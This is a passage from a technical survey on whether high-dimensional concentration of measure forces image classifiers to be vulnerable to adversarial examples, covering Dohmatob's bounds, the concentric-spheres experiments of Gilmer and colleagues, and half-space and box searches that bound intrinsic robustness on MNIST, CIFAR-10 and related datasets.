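Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proved a "no free lunch" theorem that covers many of the same distributions. It treats each class separately. Suppose the images of cats have a probability density proportional to e^(−v(x)). For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, v curves upward by 1/σ² in every direction. The theorem requires v to curve upward by at least that much everywhere, so that the density falls away at least as sharply as the Gaussian's. If the data lie on a curved surface, the surface's curvature counts towards the total, so the theorem also covers spheres.

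For correlated Gaussian data, the condition holds only if σ is at least as large as the spread in the widest direction, so the theorem has the same weakness on images as the formula of Prescott and colleagues.

If the classifier errs on a share α of the class, Dohmatob's critical radius is

r = σ√(2 ln(1/α)).

At any budget ε above r, at most a fraction e^(−(ε−r)²/2σ²) of the class is beyond the adversary's reach. At ε = 2r, this fraction is no larger than the original error rate. The average distance from an input in the class to the nearest error is at most r + σ√(π/2), or about r + 1.25σ.

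Dohmatob's bound is more general than the exact Gaussian formula, but its constants are worse. At 1% error, the critical radius r is 3.03σ, and the bound guarantees that half of the class is within reach only at 4.21σ, compared with 2.33σ for the exact formula. In the example with independent pixels of spread 0.25, a budget of 0.5 is below the critical radius unless the error rate is above 13.5%. To guarantee that half of the class is within reach at that budget, Dohmatob's bound needs an error rate of 71%, while the exact formula needs 2.3%. Dohmatob's bound is therefore uninformative about a classifier with 3% error at this budget, although the exact formula, which holds for the same data, shows that more than half of the class is within reach.

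Because the theorem treats classes separately, its bounds depend on how errors are distributed among them. Suppose a classifier for ten equally common classes has an error rate of 1%, and all of its errors are on cats. Its error rate on cats is then 10%, and the theorem gives a finite critical radius for that class. For the other nine classes, α is zero, so the critical radius is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

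A class of photographs is unlikely to meet the condition with a small σ. If most cat pictures are either indoor or outdoor scenes, for example, the density may have two peaks with a dip between them, and v curves downward in the dip. Dohmatob allows some departure from the ideal shape. The theorem still holds, with a larger σ, if we multiply a density that meets the condition by a factor that varies within fixed limits. But if the factor is ten times as large in some places as in others, both σ and the critical radius become ten times as large.

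Dohmatob also states a version for the ℓ∞ norm with a radius √n times smaller. For 3,072 independent values of spread 0.25 and 1% error, this would put the critical radius at about 3.5 grey levels, well below the CIFAR-10 budget of eight. That version can't be right in general. If the errors are the 1% of images in which one particular value is darkest, an adversary must be able to darken that value by about 148 levels to cause errors on half of all images, however many other values there are. The proof goes wrong in converting between the norms. Every change within an ℓ∞ budget of ε has a Euclidean length of at most ε√n, but the proof relies on the converse, which is false because a change of length ε√n can be concentrated in a single value.

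Dohmatob attacked an MNIST network with 98% accuracy under growing ℓ∞ budgets. Its accuracy declined slowly at first and then collapsed, as accuracy had on simulated Gaussian data. Dohmatob thought this suggested that the theorem might apply more widely, but called for more experiments. The similarity is weak evidence that concentration is the cause, because accuracy would follow a curve of this shape whenever most images are at roughly similar distances from an error, for whatever reason.

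### Why "any constant error" does not settle a finite case

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, summarizes these theorems as showing that, on high-dimensional problems with concentrated classes, every test example is close to a point that an imperfect classifier gets wrong. Mahloujifar and colleagues give an asymptotic version, in which perturbations of size O(1/√n) in a normal Lévy family raise any constant error rate to an adversarial risk arbitrarily close to 1.

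"Constant" here describes a sequence of classifiers, one for each dimension n, whose error rates all stay above some fixed positive number as n grows. That number can be 1% or one in a billion. O(1/√n) means at most some multiple of 1/√n, and the multiple depends on the error rate and on k₁ and k₂. A theorem of this kind describes what happens once n is large enough. A CIFAR-10 classifier is a single case with n = 3,072, and whether that is large enough depends on the constants that the notation omits.

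When the coordinates are independent, the constants in the bound are known. Suppose a small perturbation is one that changes at most 1% of the coordinates. Solving the Lévy-family formula for n, the number of coordinates, shows that a 1% error rate guarantees that half of all inputs are within a small perturbation of an error once n exceeds ln(200)/0.01², or about 53,000. A CIFAR-10 picture has far fewer coordinates than this. An ImageNet input has 150,528, so the guarantee would apply if those values were independent.

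The asymptotic result still holds if the error rate shrinks towards zero more slowly than exponentially in n, for example as e^(−√n). The theorem then guarantees that the share of coordinates the adversary needs to change also shrinks towards zero as n grows. At n = 3,072, this error rate is about one error in 10²⁴ inputs, and the bound on the share is 13.5%, or 415 coordinates.

The 1/√n scaling also depends on measuring a perturbation relative to the typical distance between inputs. For independent Gaussian values with standard deviation 0.25, the implied radius at 1% error is 0.58 in any number of dimensions, while the typical distance between two inputs grows from about 20 at 3,072 dimensions to about 137 at 150,528. The radius therefore shrinks relative to that distance, but adding dimensions does not bring it closer to a fixed ℓ2 test budget of 0.5.

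For images, more pixels may not bring even the relative gain. Replacing each pixel in a collection of pictures with a two-by-two block of the same colour quadruples the number of values and doubles every Euclidean distance between pictures. The typical distance and σ_max therefore both double, and the implied radius remains the same fraction of the typical distance. Repeating the enlargement takes n to infinity without making the collection any more concentrated, so these pictures do not form a normal Lévy family. Real high-resolution photographs contain some new detail, and the size of any relative gain depends on how independently that detail varies.

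## Networks trained on concentric spheres

Unlike photographs, artificial data can meet the assumptions of these theorems exactly. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks on points from two concentric spheres to test their proposal that a nonzero error rate alone can explain adversarial examples. Their paper was earlier titled *Adversarial Spheres*.

### The data and the theorem

Each input is a list of 500 numbers. Half of the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, spread evenly over each surface, and the label records which sphere. A classifier can label every input correctly by computing the input's distance from the centre and answering "outer" if it exceeds 1.15. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

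When Gilmer and colleagues look for errors near an input, they count only those on the same sphere as the input. The correct label therefore stays the same however far the adversary moves the point, and the three definitions of an adversarial example agree for every point that the classifier labels correctly.

*Adversarial Spheres* proves that if a classifier has accuracy p ≥ 1/2 on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions.

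1. Among all error sets that cover a given share of the sphere, a cap has the largest average distance from the other points. Gilmer and colleagues take this from a 1977 paper by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman. It is enough to prove the bound for a cap.
2. When n is large, the height of a random point above the equator follows a bell curve with spread 1/√n. A cap that covers a share α of the sphere therefore begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√n.
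3. A point has to climb from its own height to the edge of the cap. Random points have an average height of zero, so the average climb is about the height of the edge. Near the equator, a short step along the surface is almost exactly as long as the climb it achieves.

The published sketch has an extra factor of √2 in the last step, which does not change the order of the bound. The factor isn't needed at the distances relevant here, and Gilmer and colleagues omit it from the curve they plot. Their curve is the same as the one for the implied radius of Gaussian data with σ = 1/√n.

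*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) derives a version that has explicit constants and doesn't require n to be large. The average distance is at most (√(2 ln(1/α)) + √(π/2))/√(n − 1). The table gives the values of both formulas for n = 500.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Average distance for a cap | Share of the typical distance between points | Bound with explicit constants |
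|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 7% | 0.19 |
| 0.01% | 0.17 | 12% | 0.25 |
| One in ten million | 0.23 | 16% | 0.31 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.30 | 21% | 0.37 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.41 | 29% | 0.49 |

As with Gaussian data, the average distance to the nearest error grows slowly as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 10⁻¹¹, which is too low for any test to measure, this distance is still no more than 0.30, the distance from any point to the other sphere.

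### A network with no errors on 20 million points

Gilmer and colleagues first trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. They used 50 million training points without repeating any. They then tested the network on ten million random points from each sphere and found no errors.

A search found errors by starting from a random point and repeatedly moving it a small step in the direction that most raised the network's score for the wrong answer. After each step, the search rescaled the point to its original radius to keep it on its sphere. The average distance to the nearest error found this way was 0.18, about an eighth of the typical distance between two points.

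Some researchers had suggested that adversarial examples are inputs that the data distribution never produces. The errors found on the sphere are counterexamples, because the distribution makes every point on a sphere equally likely. When Gilmer and colleagues let the search leave the inner sphere, it found points that the network classified as outer at an average distance of only 0.08, although the ideal boundary is 0.15 away.

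The effect requires high dimension. In two dimensions, the same kind of network appeared to make no errors on either circle after training on only 100 points. About 60 dimensions was the highest at which the ReLU network could be trained so that the search found no errors.

The network's errors, at an average distance of 0.18, are closer than the theorem requires. Finding no errors in ten million tests puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about three in ten million. A cap of that size would be 0.22 away on average, and a smaller one would be farther. A cap at an average distance of 0.18 would cover about three points in 100,000, and a network that erred that often would have made nearly 300 errors in the test on the inner sphere. This network's errors are just as close, though at least 100 times rarer. If its error rate is anywhere near the upper limit, the theorem guarantees that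 it has errors near most points, but the network is somewhat more fragile than it has to be.

### Three architectures and one curve

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere, but the errors form 100 small caps in random directions instead of one large cap. By the same approximation, the average distance to the nearest error falls from 0.10 to about 0.05.

Gilmer and colleagues compared trained networks with the curve for a single cap. They used three architectures in 500 dimensions: the small ReLU network, a large one with eight layers and more than 29 million parameters, and a simpler "quadratic" network. They trained each architecture on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 100,000 points, or on an unlimited supply of new ones, and measured the networks at several stages of training. Networks of all three architectures lay close to the curve, so on this problem a network's error rate alone predicted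 its average distance to an error fairly well.

Each error rate was estimated from 100,000 random points, and each average distance by running the search from 100 random points for 1,000 steps of length 0.001. The comparison excluded networks once they became too accurate for 100,000 points to reveal their errors. The agreement therefore covers only error rates down to perhaps one in 10,000, and the first ReLU network's error rate is lower than that.

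Like the attacks on image classifiers, the search can miss closer errors, so the distances it finds are only upper limits. A few models appear slightly above the curve, where the theorem allows none, and Gilmer and colleagues attribute this to noise in both estimates. Sampling noise in the distances should be small, because averaging over 100 points leaves an uncertainty of about 0.005 if the errors form a cap. Missed errors are harder to rule out. If the search often overestimated the distances, the real error sets would be less cap-like than the plot suggests. The theorem would be unaffected, since it gives only a maximum distance.

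### Errors too rare to sample

The quadratic network is simple enough to analyse exactly. Its hidden units square their inputs, and after a suitable rotation of the coordinates, the network computes a weighted sum of squares, w₁z₁² + … + w₅₀₀z₅₀₀², and classifies the point as outer if the sum exceeds 1. It classifies every point correctly if and only if every weight lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. If one weight is 1.2, the point on the inner sphere along that axis gives a sum of 1.2, and the network misclassifies it as outer.

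Random points on the inner sphere are almost never close to an axis. Each squared coordinate of a typical point is around 1/500, so the weighted sum is close to the average of the 500 weights. If that average is about 0.8, the network classifies nearly every point correctly even when many individual weights are far out of range, because weights that are too high offset those that are too low.

Gilmer and colleagues found such a network by training on a fixed set of a million points. It made no errors on 20 million random points, even though 394 of its 500 weights were out of range. They estimated its error rate from the weights using the central limit theorem, which says that a sum of many independent terms roughly follows a bell curve. The final version of the paper puts the estimate near 10⁻²⁰, revised from 10⁻¹¹ in an earlier version. They acknowledge that such estimates are unreliable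 for errors this rare, but the method matched the measured error rate wherever errors were common enough to count. Even at an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, their theorem limits the average distance to an error to about 0.41, the value for a cap.

The same architecture learned a perfect solution when it trained on 50 million new points. All 500 weights were in the range required for perfect classification. The error rate was exactly zero, so the theorem no longer constrained the network. No feasible test on random points could distinguish this network from the previous one.

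Gilmer and colleagues also started the quadratic network from weights that classified every point correctly. When they trained it on the fixed set of a million points, errors appeared within 1,000 steps. The average loss on test points kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, because training minimized the average loss and errors this rare contribute almost nothing to it.

### How far the result carries

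On the concentric spheres, an error rate of one in ten million is enough to put half of the inner sphere within about 0.23 of a misclassified point. A tiny error rate therefore does not by itself make a concentration bound vacuous. If the bounds are weak for image classifiers, the low error rates of those classifiers can't be the only reason.

The theorem doesn't rule out robustness on the spheres either, but an average distance above 0.23 requires an error rate below about one in ten million. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the result as the first attempt to explain adversarial examples by high-dimensional geometry. They are wrong to summarize it as showing that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier, because an optimal classifier has no errors on the spheres.

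*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a robust classifier for concentric spheres that uses features computed from a graph. The graph links every pair of points closer together than a threshold just above √2. Two points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point 1.64, and two outer points 1.84. With high probability, the inner points therefore all link to one another and the outer points link to nothing. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails on the same data because an outer point is usually closer to inner points than to other outer points.

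The comparison with images fails because the data are spread differently. On the sphere, each of the 500 directions holds 0.2% of the total variance, so there is no high-variance direction along which an error set could lie far from most inputs. In the correlated-pixel model of CIFAR-10, with σ_max = 8, a single direction holds a third of the variance. At a 1% error rate, the implied radius is 7% of the typical distance between inputs on the sphere and 95% in the image model.

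Dividing the total variance by the variance in the widest direction expresses the same difference as a number of dimensions. The result is 500 for the sphere and three for the image model. By this measure, the model is about as concentrated as a sphere in three dimensions, where a cap with 1% of the surface begins almost at the pole. The estimate is rough, but even the lowest possible value of σ_max for CIFAR-10, 2.9, raises the number only to about 22. Gilmer and colleagues recognized the problem, and for MNIST they constructed a half-space that contains 1% of the digits and is far from most of the others.

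Trained image networks don't all fall on a single curve of error rate against distance to the nearest error. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 100 CIFAR-10 test images were from the nearest point where a network's answer changes. It compared two versions of a standard image architecture that differed in accuracy, each with and without adversarial training. The distance depended much more on the training method than on the architecture or test accuracy. On the spheres, by contrast, networks with the same error rate had nearly the same distance to an error.

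Gilmer and colleagues argued that, given their theorem, explaining why models are vulnerable to adversarial examples comes down to explaining why they make any errors at all. They made this claim only for the spheres, which they called an extremely simple problem, and said it was unclear whether a similar theorem would hold for images. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhilin Zhao calls the bound "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible". Zhao says the bound alone likely does not explain practical adversarial examples, because images are not spread evenly over a sphere and may lie close to a structured surface of much lower dimension.

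## Measuring concentration in image datasets

No one has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so we can't calculate h(α, ε) for them as we can for points on a sphere. But h is a minimum over all sets of probability at least α, so any one of these sets gives an upper bound on it. If a set contains 5% of CIFAR-10 images and its ε-expansion contains 6%, then h(5%, ε) is at most 6%. A lower bound on adversarial risk that uses only the error rate then can't exceed 6% for a classifier that errs on 5% of images, because the bound must also hold for a classifier that errs on exactly that set.

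A ceiling at one error rate also holds at every lower one. Any set that contains at least 5% of images also contains at least 1%, so the minimum at 1% is taken over every set considered at 5%, and possibly others, and cannot be higher. The ceiling of 6% would therefore apply to the best standard CIFAR-10 classifier, which has an error rate of 0.5%, but not to a classifier that errs on 10% of images.

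The search for such a set can be crude, because a poor search still gives a valid upper bound, though a looser one. Three studies published between 2018 and 2021 ran such searches on small images.

### A half-space of handwritten digits

After their experiments on spheres, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether a similar theorem could hold for MNIST. An error set that contains 1% of the true distribution of digits must include new images as well as those already in the dataset. If the set were just one in every hundred MNIST images, its real probability would be close to zero, because the true distribution would almost never produce exactly the same images again.

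One estimate for MNIST uses a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is perpendicular to the direction along which the 60,000 training digits vary most, and 1% of those digits lie beyond it. The half-space also contains 1% of the 10,000 test digits, which were not used to choose it, and the average test digit is 6.59 away from it in the ℓ2 norm.

The researchers trained an ordinary convolutional network (the standard design for images). It had an error rate of 0.7%, and its errors were 1.3 away on average. The error rate alone cannot guarantee an average distance below 6.59, because a half-space containing 1% of the digits is that far away on average, and one containing 0.7% is farther. The network's errors are therefore about five times closer than its error rate requires.

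Gilmer and colleagues also quote figures for an adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues. It had an error rate of 1.4%, twice that of the ordinary network, but its errors were about 5.0 away. Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat smaller, since an attack can miss the nearest error. Even so, error rate and distance don't move together on MNIST as they did on the spheres.

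Another half-space, placed across a direction in which the digits hardly vary, contained only 0.01% of the digits, yet the average digit was 0.084 away from it. So errors that make up 1% of MNIST digits can be far from most digits, even though errors a hundred times rarer can be very close to them.

An average distance doesn't show what share of images lies within a given budget. The usual MNIST budget is also in the ℓ∞ norm, and a change of 0.3 to each of 784 pixel values can have a Euclidean length of up to 8.4, which exceeds the average distance of 6.59. The half-space of Gilmer and colleagues therefore doesn't show how much risk a theorem could prove unavoidable in the tests that people run.

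### Searching with boxes and balls

In their 2019 paper, Mahloujifar and colleagues measured that share directly. They didn't know the probability density of images, so they counted images in a sample instead. They couldn't check every possible set, so they searched only a limited family, whose complexity depends on a number T.

For the ℓ∞ norm, each set in the family consists of all points outside T boxes, where a box gives each pixel value its own permitted range. Images form dense clusters, and an error set at the edge of a cluster will cover it as soon as the set expands. The search therefore places boxes around the clusters and keeps the error set outside the boxes, at least ε from the clusters.

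1. For each training image, measure the distance to its 50th-nearest neighbour, and rank the images from the most crowded to the least.
2. Keep the most crowded share q of the images, and divide them into T clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups points around T centres.
3. Enclose each cluster in the smallest box centred on the cluster's centre.
4. Widen every box by ε on all sides. The error set is everything outside the widened boxes, and any image within ε of it must lie outside the original boxes.
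5. If the error set contains at least a share α of the images, raise q. Otherwise lower it. Repeat until q is settled to within 0.005.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best result used 40 boxes. The error set contained 5.94% of the test images, and its expansion contained 18.13%. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, ten boxes gave an error set of 1.15% and an expansion of 7.24%.

Mahloujifar and colleagues then matched their sets to networks that Madry and colleagues published in 2018. The CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 12.70% and a robust error of 52.96%. A set with 14.22% of the images grew to only 29.21%, so the error rate could not account for at least 23 points of the network's robust error. The gap was much smaller on MNIST, where the network had an error rate of 1.20% and a robust error of 10.70%, and a set with 1.35% of the digits grew to 8.28%. They inferred that the MNIST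 network was close to the best robustness possible at its error rate.

A set that grows to 8.28% shows only that h is at most 8.28%. A network can be near the limit only if h is not much lower than that, so that inference depends on the search having found a set that grows almost as little as any set can.

### The ℓ2 results

For the ℓ2 norm, the error set is a union of balls centred on training images. The search adds one ball at a time, testing every training image as a centre with many different radii and keeping the ball that takes in the fewest extra images when expanded by ε. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared the result with the half-space method of Gilmer and colleagues. Each table entry gives the share of test images in the set, then the share in the expanded set.

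| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Half-space | Union of balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 1.18% → 3.92% | 1.07% → 2.19% |
| MNIST | 3.16 | 1.18% → 9.73% | 1.02% → 4.15% |
| MNIST | 4.74 | 1.18% → 23.40% | 1.07% → 10.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2453 | 5.27% → 5.58% | 5.16% → 5.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4905 | 5.27% → 5.93% | 5.14% → 5.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9810 | 5.27% → 6.47% | 5.12% → 6.56% |

On MNIST, the balls expand about half as fast as the half-space at the larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, the two methods give nearly the same result. At a budget close to the usual 0.5, expanding a set that contains about 5% of the images adds only 0.7 percentage points.

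The CIFAR-10 half-space also provides a check on the Gaussian model with correlated pixels. With a spread of 8 along the widest direction, the formula predicts that a perturbation budget of 0.4905 raises the error rate from 5.27% to 5.96%. The measured rate is 5.93%, so the rough model is close to the data at this budget.

The gap between a trained network and a union of balls is wider in the ℓ2 norm than in the ℓ∞ norm. Schott and colleagues designed an MNIST network to resist ℓ2 changes. Its error rate was 1.00%, and its robust error at a budget of 1.5 was 20.00%. A union of balls containing 1.08% of the digits grew to contain only 2.12% when expanded by the same budget.

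### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that the smallest expansion in the family converges to the true h(α, ε) with probability 1 as T grows without bound, provided the sample contains at least T⁴ images at each stage. The theorem assumes that the input space is well-behaved and that h doesn't jump at the chosen error rate.

The proof needs a large T because a few boxes can't closely approximate the set that expands most slowly. But a family with too many boxes can overfit the sample, so that a set appears to expand slowly among the training images and then expands much faster among new ones. For a fixed T, a large enough sample accurately estimates the share of images in every set in the family at once. The estimates must also be accurate for the expanded sets, and they are for boxes because expanding a box produces another box. Mahloujifar and colleagues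 also tried sets defined by a neural network, which have no such guarantee, and found a large gap between the results on training and test images.

CIFAR-10's 60,000 images correspond to a T of about 15 under the T⁴ rule. The search used 40 boxes at a budget of 8/255 and 75 at 16/255. The rule describes a rate of growth and sets no threshold for a single case, but the results do show overfitting. At 8/255, the expansion contained 13.69% of the training images and 18.13% of the test images. At 16/255, it contained 19.77% and 28.83%.

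The theorem also concerns the best set in the family, which the clustering method may not find. These limitations affect the claim about MNIST, which treats 8.28% as an estimate of h, but not the ceilings, which need only a fixed set and an accurate count on new images.

### Searching with half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues returned to half-spaces in 2021, this time with the ℓ∞ norm. A half-space gives each image a score, a weighted sum of its pixel values, and counts the image as an error if the score passes a threshold. An adversary who can change every pixel value by up to ε can raise the score by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The expansion of a half-space is therefore another half-space with a lower threshold, so it is easy to count the images in it.

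Suppose the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, so that the adversary can move the score by at most ε. The half-space then expands slowly only if the score varies a lot from image to image. No such weighted sum varies more than the most variable single pixel value. This favours scores that depend on one pixel value, which are optimal when pixels are independent and Gaussian. Real pixel values aren't Gaussian, though, and the expansion depends on how many images lie in a narrow strip next to the threshold, so the search tries many scores between the two extremes.

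1. Compute the principal components of the training images. Each is a list of weights, one per pixel value.
2. Raise the weights in each component to higher and higher powers, keeping their signs, and rescale them. Weights of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, become about 0.87 and 0.49 when squared and rescaled. Higher powers shift the score towards a single pixel value.
3. For each resulting score, set the threshold so that a share α of the training images passes it, and count how many more images are within ε.
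4. Keep the half-space with the smallest expansion, and measure it on images that the search has not used.

Prescott and colleagues first tried the method on data with a known answer. They drew 30,000 lists of 784 independent Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and set the ℓ∞ budget to 1. At an error rate of 50%, the exact value of h is Φ(1), or 84.13%. The search found a half-space whose expansion contained 84.18%. For a target error rate of 5%, it found a set that grew from 5.20% to 26.37%. The exact value for a set that starts at 5.20% is 26.6%.

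On the same data, the box search found a set that covered 6.21% of it before expansion and 89.75% after. At an error rate of 50%, every set the search found expanded to cover all of the data.

Most of this failure occurs because a box has boundaries in every dimension, while a half-space has only one boundary. To contain 95% of these lists, a single box must extend about four standard deviations either side of zero in all 784 dimensions. If every side moves in by one standard deviation, each dimension excludes only about 0.3% of the lists, but all 784 together exclude about 89%.

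The Gaussian test is easier than it looks because the theory proves that half-spaces are optimal for such data. The test shows that the search can find a good half-space, but not that half-spaces are the right sets for photographs. For photographs, the check is how much a half-space grows when expanded. An expansion can't be smaller than the set it starts from, so if the half-space barely grows, no other kind of set could do much better.

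The next table compares the two searches on held-out images. It gives the share of images in each set, followed by the share in the set's expansion. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey-scale pictures of clothes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.11% → 5.89% | 1.24% → 1.52% |
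| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.21% → 9.92% | 1.27% → 1.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 6.05% → 13.66% | 5.22% → 5.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% → 18.87% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |

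On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, h(5.22%, ε) must lie between 5.22% and 6.28%, so a better search could lower the upper bound by at most about one percentage point. With the boxes, the range had been twelve points.

The new figure for MNIST overturns the 2019 remark that the network of Madry and colleagues was close to the limit. That network had an error rate of 1.20% and a robust error of 10.70%. A set of measure 1.25% shows that an error rate of 1.20% can force a robust error of at most 1.75%, less than a fifth of the network's. The network seemed close to the limit because the earlier search had missed sets that expand much more slowly.

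### The ceilings and today's networks

Networks have improved since 2018, so the gap between ceiling and robust error could have closed. The table compares the ceilings with the robust errors of the leading networks on RobustBench and the two MNIST networks of Melis and colleagues.

| Dataset and budget | Error rate | Robust error | Ceiling on the forced risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 (adversarially trained) | 0.57% | at least 6.17% | 1.75% |
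| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 (provably stable) | 1.15% | 5.36% to 6.02% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 6.32% | at least 26.29% | about 7.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 4.46% | at least 15.03% | about 5.8% |

The CIFAR-10 figure for the ℓ∞ norm needs an extra step, because the leading network errs on 6.32% of images and the measured half-space contains only 5.22%. The half-space measured for 16/255 grows from 5.19% to 7.34% when expanded by that distance, so after the first 8/255 it contains roughly 6.2%. This intermediate set is itself a half-space, and expanding it by another 8/255 takes it to 7.34%. The ceiling is therefore about 7.3% at an error rate of 6.2%, and about 7.5% at 6.32%.

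About 19 points of the leading network's robust error on CIFAR-10 must then come from something other than its error rate. This portion is larger for typical robust networks. Bunzel lists 98 adversarially trained networks for this dataset and budget, with an average error rate of 12.5% and an average robust error of 46.6%. Even the loose upper bound from the box search, 29.21% at an error rate of 14.22%, is well below 46.6%.

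The gap is largest for standard networks. The same ceilings apply to them because their error rates are lower, but attacks at these budgets succeed on nearly every image.

### Sampling error and very low error rates

The ceiling rests on a few tens of thousands of images, which may be too few for the guarantee Prescott and colleagues give for their method. To find the best half-space to within an error of δ, the sample should grow in proportion to n log n/δ², where n is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10 and a δ of one percentage point, n log n/δ² is about 250 million, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it.

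An upper bound requires far less, because the half-space doesn't have to be the best one, as long as it is fixed before anyone counts the held-out images. Prescott and colleagues split each dataset in half, which leaves 30,000 CIFAR-10 images for the count. A share of 6.28% measured on 30,000 images has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, and the five repetitions with different splits varied by 0.13 points. Sampling error of this size is negligible compared with a gap of 19 points.

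The results are less informative about very low error rates, because all three studies looked for slowly expanding sets with at least about 1% of the images. The best standard classifiers have error rates of 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.09% on MNIST. The ceilings on the forced risk, 6.28% for CIFAR-10 and 1.75% for MNIST, still apply at these rates, so such error rates can't force most images to be near an error. But the ceilings don't show that the forced risk is only slightly above the error rate, since the MNIST ceiling is nearly 20 times the error rate.

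Settling that would require repeating the search at the lower rates. This looks feasible on CIFAR-10, where 0.5% of 30,000 held-out images is 150. On MNIST, 0.09% of 35,000 held-out digits is about 32, and chance alone would change that number by nearly a fifth. An error rate of 0.01% would correspond to only three or four digits.

### Larger images

The images in these studies are at most 32 pixels on a side. In a June 2026 review of this work, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cited only measurements on low-resolution datasets and noted that nobody had measured how concentration changes as the resolution of the same images increases. There appears to be no published measurement of h on full-size ImageNet photographs.

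For the ℓ∞ norm, the set of photographs in which one chosen pixel value is very dark fills part of the gap, because adding pixels doesn't affect how fast the set expands. If that value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, a budget of 4/255 expands a set containing 21.38% of the photographs (the error rate of the leading robust ImageNet network) to about 23%. The network's robust error is 40.32%. This calculation is illustrative, but checking it would require only the distribution of one pixel value, which is far easier to measure than the distribution of whole photographs.

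The closest thing to a published measurement uses generated images. In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used BigGAN, a model that turns 120 random Gaussian numbers into an image of a chosen class. They generated images from ten ImageNet classes, such as airliners and tabby cats, and shrank them from 128 to 32 pixels a side, which is closer to the size of CIFAR-10 images than ImageNet images.

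Because the program's inputs are Gaussian, the exact isoperimetric inequality applies to them. What remains is to find how far a picture can move when its input moves a little. If a step of length r in the inputs changes the picture by at most Lr, except for a share δ of pictures, then a classifier that errs on a share α of each class has an adversarial risk of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L) − δ.

L plays the same role here as the largest spread does for correlated Gaussian pixels. It was between 10 and 15 for the classes listed. With an error rate of 15% and an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, the formula gives a risk of at least 18.2%, so robust accuracy can be at most 81.8%. The best network that Zhang and colleagues trained on these images had a robust accuracy of 49.1%.

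Unlike a slowly expanding set, a lower bound of 18.2% shows only that one theorem is weak, because the true h for these pictures could be much higher. Zhang and colleagues recognized this problem and looked for evidence that would bound h from above. They attacked their networks again, but allowed only changes that led to other pictures the program could produce. A classifier that made only a network's errors on these pictures, and answered correctly everywhere else, would have the same error rate as the network and an adversarial risk equal to the success rate of a perfect attack of this kind.

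The restricted attacks succeeded much less often than ordinary ones, and the resulting robustness was close to the formula's limit, especially for the ImageNet classes. This evidence is weaker than a count of images in a half-space, because the restricted attack is difficult to run and may miss errors. L is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the largest change among 2,000 inputs sampled near each starting point. This method tends to underestimate L and so overstate the forced risk.

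The density estimates of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cover larger images, up to 96 pixels a side, but they are based on a different property, the volume that each class of images occupies. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data sit mostly in regions of very small volume. It calls such data "concentrated", a word with almost the opposite implication in the theorems about h, where concentration rules out robustness. To test the condition, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around each class, aligned with the class's principal components, and calculated the box's volume.

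An image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 values, and the calculated volume is zero unless a class has more images than that. Their classes had a few hundred to a few thousand images, so they flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered these to make at least 30,000 versions per class. In the vegetable seed collection, the logarithm of the volume, divided by the number of values, fell from an average of −0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to −2.91 at 96 by 96. The other two collections showed the same trend.

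A small volume doesn't determine h. For correlated Gaussian data in the ℓ2 norm, h depends only on the spread in the widest direction, whereas the volume depends on the spread in every direction. Greatly reducing the spread in a thousand minor directions shrinks the volume enormously but doesn't change h. The volume estimates therefore can't be used to extend the ceilings to larger images.

### From an error set to a classifier

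Every ceiling describes a hypothetical classifier that is wrong inside the chosen set and right everywhere else. The ceilings show that a low but nonzero error rate doesn't rule out robustness. However, as Prescott and colleagues acknowledge, these hypothetical classifiers may not be learnable.

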